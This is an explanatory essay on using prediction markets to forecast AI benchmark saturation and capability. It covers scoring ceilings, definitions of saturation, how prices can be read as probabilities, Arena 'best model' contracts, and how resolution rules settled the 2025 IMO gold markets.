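# Using prediction markets to forecast AI benchmark saturation and real-world capability

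## Benchmarks, saturation and what a market price says

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) work mostly with benchmark scores and probabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The probabilities may come from a survey, a panel of experts or a prediction market, which is an exchange where people trade claims about future events. Forecasters combine the two when they ask questions such as "Will any system score 90% on this test before July?" and take a market price or a survey median as the answer. To judge that answer, a reader needs to know how benchmark scores are produced, what people mean when they call a test saturated, and why a price of 40 cents might indicate a 40% chance.

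### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified is a fairly typical benchmark. It has 500 small Python programming problems taken from real bug reports for open-source software. An AI system writes a code change for each problem, and automatic tests check the change. The score is the percentage of problems for which the change passes.

The harness is the software around a model that sets which tools the model can use, how much it can remember and how many attempts it gets. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, because one benchmark may have several public leaderboards with different set-ups and scoring.

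Some benchmarks are not scored as percentages. RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, each with starting code for the system to improve. On each problem, 0 means no better than the starting code and 1 means as good as human experts, and the final score is the average. Scores can exceed 1, and Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the maximum at about 1.82. It notes that some survey respondents forecast scores above that, probably because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

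Chance also affects a score. If a system answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of the score is roughly $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. A score of 90% on 400 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over a rival is weak evidence that a system is better.

### Three meanings of saturation

Tests wear out. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of school and professional subjects, was for years a standard measure of what a language model knows. Several of the strongest models now score above 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score at all. (The silence alone proves little. A developer may also leave out a test because of its cost, or because the result does not suit the way it wants to present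 the model.)

People use the word "saturation" loosely. Some mean that the best system has passed a fixed threshold, such as 90%, and others mean that it has matched humans. Still others mean that it has reached the highest score the test allows, which is often below 100% because some questions are faulty. Akhtar and colleagues found no agreed working definition in the research literature either.

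An invented test makes the difference plain. It has 400 questions, one mark each, and human specialists average 80%. The answer key is wrong on 28 questions, so a system that gets everything right still scores only 372 out of 400, or 93%. The best score develops like this:

| Date | Best score | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 68% | |
| January 2026 | 81% | Systems pass the human level |
| July 2026 | 88% | |
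| January 2027 | 91% | Systems pass the 90% threshold |
| July 2027 | 93% | Systems reach the ceiling |

The test saturates in January 2026, January 2027 or July 2027, depending on the definition of saturation, so a forecaster who predicted every score correctly could still lose a bet on the date.

If the answer key had 48 errors instead of 28, the ceiling would drop to 88%, systems would reach it in July 2026, and none would ever reach the 90% threshold unless it had picked up the wrong answers from its training data. Something like this may apply to SWE-bench Verified, though its ceiling is hard to determine even after so many people have studied the benchmark. Epoch AI, looking back on 2025, cited analyses that put the share of faulty problems between 5 and 10%, which would leave a ceiling of 90 to 95%. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found flawed checks, which reject correct solutions,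 in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 16% of the whole set and suggests a ceiling near 84%. But by Epoch AI's count, at least one model had already solved 87% of the problems, so some of the flawed checks evidently let solutions through.

The human level has a different weakness. A system can pass it and still have plenty of room to score higher. By the end of 2025, the best RE-Bench score was 1.13 (for Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems), above the human mark of 1 but well below 1.82. Human results are also often missing, and researchers have not measured the existing ones consistently.

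People usually want to know whether a test still separates the best systems, and the third meaning comes closest to that. Akhtar and colleagues build their definition on it, calling a benchmark saturated when the top systems are statistically alike and their scores are approaching the ceiling. If the top systems are alike but well short of the ceiling, they call it stagnation, because a new kind of model may still score clearly higher.

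They then measure the crowding at the top with an index, $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Values near 1 mean that the top five scores are close together. In the standard error, they replace the number of questions $n$ with $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the comparison. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks score 0.7 or more, which counts as "high" or "very high" saturation.

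That count depends a good deal on the formula's use of the square root of the number of questions. Suppose that in January 2027 the best system scores 91% on the invented test and the fifth-best scores 87%. The index is then 0.85, which is "high". With the actual 400 questions in the formula, it is 0.04, which is "low", even though a four-point gap is still too small to pass the usual 95% test for a real difference. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the count of 29.

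### What a contract is, and why its price looks like a probability

A contract on a prediction market pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. Suppose the event is that some system scores 90% on the invented test by the end of January 2027, and the contract costs 40 cents. A buyer gains 60 cents if it happens and loses 40 if it does not. Someone who puts the chance at 55% expects to gain

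$$0.55 \times 60 - 0.45 \times 40 = 33 - 18 = 15 \text{ cents}$$

on each contract, which is simply the belief minus the price. Someone who puts the chance at 30% would rather have the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen and costs 60 cents. That trader expects to gain 10 cents. The two can deal with each other: on Polymarket, one of the large exchanges, their 40 and 60 cents together make up the dollar that one of them will eventually collect.

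Purchases push the price up and sales push it down, until the people who find it too low balance the people who find it too high. That is the informal case for reading 40 cents as 40%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out conditions under which the price exactly equals the average belief of the traders. In their simplest model, each trader has wealth $y$, believes that the event has probability $q$, and cares less about an extra dollar the richer he or she already is (economists call this particular version log utility). At a price $\pi$ such a trader buys

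$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales must cancel, and they do so at only one price, the average belief weighted by wealth. Three traders with $100 each who believe 30%, 50% and 70% produce a price of 50 cents. Give the most confident of them $300 instead and the price rises to 58.

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) argued that a price reveals much less about traders' average belief than it appears to. He assumed that traders care only about their expected gain, and so stake their whole budget whenever their belief differs from the price. A barely convinced trader then moves the price as much as a certain one. The price $\pi$ settles where it equals the share of traders whose belief is above it, and the average belief can be anywhere between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi - \pi^2$. For a contract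 at 40 cents, that range is 16% to 64%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that this is the extreme case. They calculated that, for traders with ordinary caution, the gap between price and average belief is generally very small when the price is between 20 and 80 cents. Their argument seems stronger, since hardly anyone bets everything on a difference of one cent. But they concede in a footnote that the result may fail when beliefs are very widely spread, especially when traders fall into two camps. Opinion about the future of AI is sometimes divided in roughly this way.

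An average belief can also be wrong. If prices are well calibrated, about 70% of the contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this on 353 million trades on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi, and found that calibration varied with the subject and the time left. A political contract trading at 70 cents a week before its outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out. Sports contracts were close to calibrated over the last two days but not months ahead. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that the prices of Kalshi's sports contracts matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life but less well as the end approached. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into six subjects that don't include technology, so Le's figures don't provide a correction for benchmark contracts.

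Display rules, fees and risk also keep a price away from a probability. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, Polymarket shows 37%, although nobody can trade at 37 cents at that moment. Polymarket charges a trader who accepts a standing offer $0.96 on 100 technology contracts at 40 cents (under the rates that apply until 20 November 2026), and an older Kalshi formula gives $1.68. These fees come to one or two cents a contract, so a trader who thinks the probability is 40.5% has no reason to correct a price of 40 cents. A trader who cannot afford to lose the stake will buy few contracts, however good they look.

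There may also be very few traders. In an Asterisk essay (2026), a former technology chief of the forecasting site Metaculus counted dozens of AI markets on the two exchanges, with $25 million of trading on which company would have the top model by a given date. The exchanges together handle billions of dollars a month.

### Where the forecasts come from

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges that match traders' offers to buy and sell, which they list in an order book. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, whose staff decide whether an event has happened. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and leaves that decision to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. Neither depends much on AI questions for its business. Sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, by Asterisk's count.

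Manifold works like a market but uses play money. Its users write their own questions, so it can include questions too obscure for a commercial exchange. Metaculus is a prediction poll with no trading. People state probabilities, and the site combines them into one. Hypermind runs tournaments that pay cash prizes to the most accurate forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits a panel of experts, surveys them repeatedly, and reports the median and range of their answers. It also surveys superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. These venues differ in how they combine many opinions into one number, and in whether and how they reward accuracy.

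### Two questions

People use prediction markets to forecast both when AI systems will saturate a benchmark and when they will do useful work, meaning work that a buyer would accept and pay for. Benchmark scores are much easier to look up than evidence of useful work, so it is tempting to use the first forecast as a stand-in for the second.

A benchmark can saturate for reasons that have little to do with usefulness. The systems may have mastered the skill, the test may have too few questions to separate them, or the remaining questions may be faulty. Even real mastery covers only the tasks in the test. As Epoch AI points out, RE-Bench problems give a system quick, clear feedback and rarely require it to do several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore does not imply that a laboratory could hand its research over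 to the system.

At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers to forecast both AI benchmark scores and revenue for the end of the year, and 421 people took part. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a rough measure of what customers will pay for, the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure included in the survey. Epoch AI estimates that with a current figure, and growth at the top of the range that many respondents used, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion.

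## Choosing what to forecast

A bet on whether AI is "getting better" can't be settled, so a forecaster first has to pick a quantity that other people can look up. The five common choices are a benchmark score on a fixed date, the date on which scores cross a threshold, a rank on a leaderboard, a composite index that pools many benchmarks, and a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters who care mainly about economic use can also forecast revenue, adoption or jobs. An accurate forecast of one of these quantities can be almost useless to someone who needs a different one.

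### Scores and thresholds

In the invented 400-question test, the best score was 81% in January 2026 and the ceiling is 93%. A forecaster might have predicted in January that the best score in July would be 87%, with an 80% chance of it falling between 84% and 90%. A user can see from this how fast the forecaster expects scores to rise and how unsure the forecaster is, and can work out a rough probability for any threshold in that range.

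The forecast loses its value when scores are near the ceiling. Once systems reach 93%, anyone can correctly predict 93% for every later date, however much newer systems improve. SWE-bench Verified is probably close to that point. Other tests have room left. AA-Omniscience, which measures factual recall and made-up answers, is scored from -100 to 100, and the best model had only 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

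A forecast of a date contains much the same information, arranged differently. The best score so far never falls, so if $T$ is the date on which systems first reach 90% and $S_t$ is the best score at time $t$, then

$$P(T \le t) = P(S_t \ge 90\%).$$

Dates are harder to forecast when progress slows, though. The error in the date is roughly the error in the score divided by the speed of improvement. On the invented test, the best score rises 7 points in the first half of 2026, so a forecaster whose curve is one point too high misses the date by just under a month. In the first half of 2027 the score rises only 2 points, and the same one-point error shifts the date by three months. Someone who needs lead time, perhaps to build a harder test, will still want a date, but the forecast should include a probability for "never", in case the threshold is above the ceiling.

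Traders can bet on several thresholds at once. In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* gave these prices for a score that comes from users' votes:

| Threshold | Price | Implied chance that the year's best score stops between this threshold and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 32% | 13% |
| 1,600 | 19% | 8% |
| 1,650 | 11% | 1% |
| 1,700 | 10% | 10% (1,700 or more) |

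The right-hand column is calculated by subtraction, and its last two rows look wrong. It is hard to see why a score above 1,700 should be ten times as likely as one between 1,650 and 1,700. Only $5,000 had been traded on the top threshold, so probably nobody had bothered to correct its price. Two days later, a Polymarket contract on which company would reach 1,550 first had "None in 2026" at 57%, implying a 43% chance that some company would reach it that year. The other contract priced almost the same event at 32%. Differences in the leaderboard settings may explain part of the gap, but I would not rely on either figure to within ten points.

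### Composite indices

Since single benchmarks wear out, several organisations combine many of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this with a statistical model in which model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

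According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best model (GPT-6 Astra) scored 167 on the index, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A forecast of 181 for September 2027 therefore implies the same pace, while a forecast of 190 implies a marked acceleration. An index is mainly useful for showing whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. It is much less useful for understanding what a model can do, because the points have no natural meaning.

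An index also depends on a supply of unsaturated tests. A rise from 98% to 99% on a benchmark moves a model's estimated capability on that benchmark more than 17 times as far as a rise from 50% to 51%, so a few faulty questions can distort the estimate when scores are near 100%.

A forecast of an index is also incomplete without a version number, because revisions can change models' scores and rankings. In early September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both at 53 on version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index. On version 5, Tom's Hardware reports scores of 57 for Astra and 49 for Fable 5.1, with Gemini 4 Carbon in the lead at 59. The models' settings may have differed between the two rounds, so the revision may not account for the whole change.

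### Time horizons

METR collects tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%. (The hours are human hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours.)

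The two horizons can be far apart. Suppose that the odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^k$, where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ measures how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so

$$h_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/k}}.$$

If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours when $k = 1$ and only 1 hour when $k = 0.5$. A manager who wants to delegate work without checking every result should therefore ask for the 80% horizon, and might want one for an even higher success rate.

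Expert panels forecast time horizons partly because hours are easier to picture than index points and the scale has no built-in maximum. However, METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already "at least 16 hours". Whether METR reports a 50% horizon of 40 hours by some date now depends on whether it builds longer tasks, as well as on the models. The 80% horizon should remain measurable for somewhat longer because it is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

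### The "best AI model" contracts

Traders have put most of their money on rank. DeFi Rate, a trade site that compiles data from Polymarket and Kalshi, lists monthly volumes in *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). They total about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi between August 2025 and October 2026. Polymarket's volume fell from a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 to $4.2 million in October 2026, and Kalshi's October contracts attracted less than $100,000.

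The contracts depend on Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and only then sees their names. As Arena's *FAQ* explains, a statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores. It works much like a chess rating. Leaving ties aside, the chance that users prefer model A to model B is

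$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. By the formula, a seven-point lead means that users would choose Carbon 51% of the time.

Voters may prefer an answer because of how it looks. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the leaderboard, therefore introduced "style control", which separately estimates how much voters reward length, headers, bold text and lists. Arena's default table applies this correction. The December 2026 contracts on both exchanges use the table without it, so longer or more heavily formatted answers can help a model win. DeFi Rate lists a score of 1,539 for Carbon on 24 November, presumably from the uncorrected table. There was also a contract for December 2025 that used the corrected table. Accrue's *Which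 company has top AI model end of December?* gives the contract's rules.

The contracts differ in what a buyer picks and when the exchange looks:

| Contract | Buyer picks | Time of check (New York) | How the exchange finds the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, monthly | A company | Noon on the last day | Rank, then score, then alphabet |
| Polymarket, weekly | A listed model or "Other" | The stated day | Rank, then score, then alphabet |
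| Kalshi, monthly | A named model | 10 a.m. on the last day | Rank, then score, then votes, then earlier release |
| Kalshi, first by a date | A company | 10 a.m. every day until then | Sole first place on any day |

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* gives its monthly terms, and *TOPAI* gives its daily ones. The weekly rules come from a contract that Polymarket (2026) ran for 20 June. Small differences in these terms can decide who gets paid, even when nobody disputes the settlement. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models listed on Kalshi finished first, so every contract there lost, while Polymarket paid holders of Anthropic contracts twice and Google contracts once. Because an unlisted Claude model could finish first, adding up Kalshi's prices for the listed ones does not give Anthropic's chance of finishing first.

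The tie-breaks nearly always select the model with the highest score. Under the older ranking that Kalshi's terms mention, a model's rank was one plus the number of models that were clearly better. One model was clearly better than another if its margin of error lay entirely above the other's. No model can be clearly better than the top scorer, so the top scorer always ranked first, often tied with several others, and then won the tie on score. Arena has since ranked every model separately by score, and it shows uncertainty as a "rank spread" from the best to the worst plausible rank.

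That uncertainty is large at the top of the table. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the default table for the last full week of November, gives Carbon 1,527 ± 10, Argon 1,520 ± 5, Gemini 4 Neon 1,512 ± 8 and Meta's Muse Wonder 1,512 ± 6. Based on these rounded figures, Carbon's rank spread is first to fourth. The exchanges pay out on the models' order alone, regardless of the spread.

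### A price of 97%

On 24 November 2026, Google stood at 97.25% in Polymarket's contract for the end of the month. Exactly eight months earlier, PredictMarketCap (2026) had recorded 96.9% for Anthropic in the March contract. Nobody could have told from these prices alone that the leading model had improved, but Arena's users rated the later one higher. Claude Opus 4.6 won the March contract for Anthropic, and by late November its best-placed version was seventh with a score of 1,503, 24 points behind Carbon.

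The price depends on how safe the lead is. In November, Google held the top three places, its nearest rival was 15 points behind on the default table, and other companies had six days to release a better model and collect enough votes. If every lab had stopped work in March, a contract on the leading company could have stayed near 97% all year.

Arena's scores come closer to measuring progress, but they too are relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predicted vote shares unchanged. In October 2025 the leader had 1,451, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. If the scale hasn't shifted since then, Carbon's 1,527 means that users would prefer it to the earlier leader about 61% of the time. Most of the rise came before mid-October 2026, when Argon led with 1,525. Carbon then took first place with a score two points higher, a difference well within the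 margin of error.

Longer-term contracts leave more room for doubt. In June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 67%, on only $11,618 of trading. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reported that Kalshi's yearly contract had Claude at 66.2% in mid-August, with more than $8.72 million traded. By late November, Google was ahead. The earlier prices could still have been reasonable, since a two-thirds favourite should lose one time in three.

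Kalshi also has a yearly contract on the best coding model, which uses the coding average from the LiveBench benchmark instead of votes. Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* shows Anthropic at 62% and OpenAI at 31%. The contract still forecasts only rank, so it doesn't indicate how well the leading model will code.

### Objections to the Arena ranking

Critics of Arena have argued that its ranking favours a few large companies. A company that tests many private variants of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as quality. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of ±10 points (a standard error of about 5). On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard errors, or roughly 8 points, too high, which is more than Carbon's lead over Argon. This example doesn't show whether Google tested variants of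 Carbon in this way. The advantage shrinks after release if new votes keep coming in, but a contract may settle before that happens.

Arena defends private testing in general terms in its FAQ. It argues that AI developers try out many versions privately anyway, and that putting codenamed models on a public site at least gives ordinary users a say in which ones go forward. Arena adds a score to the leaderboard only if the model meets both Arena's policy and the developer's own criteria for release. The argument is a fair defence of testing, but Arena more or less concedes the point about selection, because the developer still decides which variants the public sees ranked. Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to model developers.

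Critics also complain about data, because a company that receives more of Arena's conversations can train its models on the kinds of request Arena's users make, and may rise in the rankings without getting better at anything else. Arena says it publishes part of its anonymised voting data and shares data with companies working to improve their models. Publishing data narrows the gap, but Arena does not promise in its FAQ that every company gets the same amount.

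New models pose a problem even without private testing. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and could otherwise rank a new model too high. In late November, Carbon had 4,255 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,109. Arena's published ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, addresses this by giving extra weight to models with fewer comparisons. The remaining effect may be small, though the evidence here comes from only one model. Argon had 1,525 points on 4,892 votes in October, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and 1,520 on 28,856 votes in late November.

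Traders can treat these biases as one more thing to predict, because the exchange pays out according to the published table, whether or not it is fair. The biases matter more to someone who uses the price as evidence of which company has the most capable model.

### Matching the quantity to the question

| What the user wants to know | Quantity to forecast | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Will this test still separate the best models next year? | Best score on a fixed date, with a range | Scores reach the ceiling |
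| How long do we have before we need a harder test? | Date of crossing a threshold, with a chance of "never" | The threshold lies above the ceiling, or progress is so slow that small errors move the date by months |
| Which company will lead on a given day? | Rank on a named leaderboard | The leaders are statistically tied, or one is too far ahead to catch |
| Is progress in general speeding up? | Composite index, with its version fixed | Its benchmarks saturate, or its compilers change the mix |
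| What is the longest task a model has an even chance of completing? | 50% time horizon | Above 16 hours, with METR's current tasks |
| What length of task will a model usually complete? | 80% time horizon | At the same limit, which it reaches later |
| Will customers pay for the work? | Revenue or adoption, forecast directly | When the reported figures are late or unreliable |

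## Writing rules that decide the outcome

After forecasters choose a quantity, someone has to write the resolution rules, which define the event, name the source that settles it and specify who decides doubtful cases. These rules determine which traders get paid, whatever AI systems turn out to be able to do. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A Manifold market on AI gold at the olympiad jumped to 93%. A Polymarket contract on what looked like the same event moved toward No, and near its end traders were paying 99.9 cents for No.

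### Two predictions about the olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds that an AI would reach the gold-medal score by 2025, with Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano reckoned that a gold would earn Yudkowsky $\log_2(16/8) = 1$ bit, so someone who had trusted them equally would then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Without a gold, Christiano would gain only $\log_2(92/84) \approx 0.13$ bits, or about 10% more weight.

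Manifold turned this into a play-money market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

The two men weren't predicting quite the same thing, though. Both had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. As Yudkowsky read its rules, developers had to make the AI open-source before the first day of the contest. He thought that a condition like this could sink a prediction even if the ability existed, so he predicted only that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano predicted a gold for an AI built before the contest it was tested on. He later explained how other wordings would have changed his number:

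| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest solves its hardest problem | 4% |
| An AI built before the contest reaches gold | 8% |
| An AI reaches gold on the 2025 problems by the end of 2025 | 10% |
| An AI reaches gold on any past olympiad, at any time | Much higher (he gave no figure) |

The market price changed a lot. It was between 40% and 58% at one point in early 2022, 69% in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a silver-level result, and above 80% in early 2025. Leading language models then scored under 5% on the US national olympiad, which probably helped push the price down. A commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put it at about 40% just before the announcements.

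### Whether an old olympiad could count

While the price was above 80%, traders argued over whether they needed to wait for the next contest. One wanted someone to test OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems. If OpenAI could confirm that the model had not been trained on them, the trader argued, a gold-level score would show that the capability existed, and the market should resolve Yes. Another trader objected that o3-mini was newer than the 2024 contest, so it couldn't count as an AI "built before" that contest. Manifold's description partly supported both traders, because it quoted Yudkowsky's wording as well as Christiano's. Christiano ended the argument by announcing that he would judge only the 2025 olympiad.

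Metaculus had a similar question about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest held in summer. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022) asked for a date, and the forecasters' combined answer was 28 November 2025. The question resolved as 3 February 2025, before that year's contest, so a result on an earlier year's problems evidently counted. Anyone who was waiting for the 2025 contest was wrong by months because of the rules.

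The case for insisting on an older model is that solutions to olympiad problems appear online almost immediately. A model that its developer finishes in December has probably seen them, and outsiders can't easily check a claim that the developer filtered them out. One trader on Manifold expected exactly this to happen at the end of 2025, and also noticed that the market leaned towards Yes, since it needed only one of the two men to accept a doubtful result. If each would accept it with probability $p$, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is

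$$1 - (1-p)^2,$$

which is 51% when $p$ is 30%.

Christiano then specified that the AI had to exist, in its final version and on its actual computers, by 15 July 2025. It had to keep to the students' time limits and submit one proof per problem, so a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best. Partly correct solutions earned no credit. If a company graded its own answers, Christiano would accept the grades as long as they looked defensible.

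### The July 2025 results

Both companies' models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. That was exactly the threshold for gold, so the ban on partial credit made no difference. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the olympiad's organisers certified Google DeepMind's result. OpenAI ran its own test and had three former medallists grade each proof until all three agreed.

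The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into such results, in remarks that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reprints. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in an easier form, lets the whole team work together or submits only the best of six answers. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might then reach gold reliably. He added that a leader whose team did badly could withdraw without telling anyone. Christiano's terms deal with most of this list. They don't cover silent withdrawals, which matter to someone who wants to know how reliable the models are but don't affect a contract that pays if *any* AI succeeds.

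Yudkowsky seems to have won by Christiano's terms, and the 93% price suggests that traders thought so too. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. The market's final settlement is unconfirmed. A Manifold page with the same title "resolved N/A" on 9 December, but that was a separate version for cash prizes, which Manifold had already cancelled by January 2025.

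Other contracts on the same achievement came out differently:

| Contract | What it required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 93% after the announcements |
| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI "must win Gold" | Yes |
| Manifold, public models | The public could use the AI before the contest | No |
| Polymarket, 2025 | One of two named sources shows a win | No at 99.9 cents near the end |

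The second row is from Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, whose creator interpreted the rule loosely, since AIs don't receive medals. The third is from Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025). Both winning models were unreleased, so the requirement for public access reversed the result.

### Polymarket's two olympiad contracts

Polymarket's 2025 contract attracted about $1 million of trading from 929 traders. Under its first sentence, the contract would pay Yes if any AI got a gold medal at the IMO by the end of the year. But it also required one of its two named sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, to show that an AI had won. This brought back the condition Yudkowsky had objected to years earlier. Neither company had open-sourced its model before the contest, so neither could win the Grand Challenge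 as he had described it.

The official settlement is unconfirmed, although prices of 99.9 cents for No and 0.1 cents for Yes leave little doubt about what traders expected. Those prices are hard to make sense of as forecasts of AI ability. They are easier to understand if the price has two parts. Let $A$ be the achievement that a reader has in mind and $R$ a ruling of Yes. Then

$$P(R) = P(A)\,P(R \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(R \mid \text{not } A).$$

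By late 2025 the achievement had happened, at least in the ordinary sense, so $P(A)$ was close to 1. The price of 0.1 cents reflected the chance that the named sources would recognise it.

Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* (2025) opened on 12 November 2025 with the same two sources. It traded at 78 cents in April 2026, though its price should have started low because traders had just had a year to see how the wording worked. It traded between 60 and 72 cents in May and at about 82 cents by early June. The students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). On 23 August the price was 15 cents.

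Many of the earlier buyers were probably betting on the title, and the price fell when the contest passed without an award from either source. Traders are unlikely to have become less confident in AI over the summer. Only $10,014 had been traded in total, so a few careless buyers could have kept the price high for months.

### When the test changes

Even a clear rule can depend on an event that is a better test of AI capability in some years than in others. The olympiad has new problems every year, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 set was, by chance, uninformative. On a difficulty scale from the US team's coach, Evan Chen, five of the six problems rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth rated 50, a level only two other olympiad problems had reached in that time. A version of Google's Gemini had already solved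 a problem rated 30 in May, so the models could reach gold without doing anything much harder than before. The one problem they failed was far harder than anything an AI had solved. Epoch AI still credits the models with reliability, because they had a single submission and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

Christiano thought that an old-fashioned theorem prover could solve certain types of problem, and that these alone would be enough for IMO gold in 10 to 20% of years. Whether a contract on gold resolves yes therefore depends partly on which problems the committee chooses.

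Fixed benchmarks avoid this, but contracts on them still need rules about tools and training data. MATH, for example, is a set of competition problems with short final answers. A model that can run a calculator will avoid arithmetic slips that would otherwise lower its score, so a contract on a MATH score should state whether calculators are allowed. It should also state what training data is allowed, because the problems are public and a model may have practised on very similar ones or on the test questions themselves. Forbidding practice on the test questions is reasonable, though an exchange can rarely verify it.

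Benchmark authors also correct their mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. A 90% score on that tier now takes 39 correct answers instead of 45. The bigger effect comes from the errors themselves, as the invented 400-question test, with its 28 faulty answers, makes clear. A system that scores 340, or 85%, has really answered 340 of the 372 sound questions correctly. If the authors drop the faulty ones, its score becomes

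$$\frac{340}{372} = 91.4\%.$$

The system has crossed the 90% threshold without changing. A contract that doesn't specify the benchmark version would leave traders to argue over whether this result counts.

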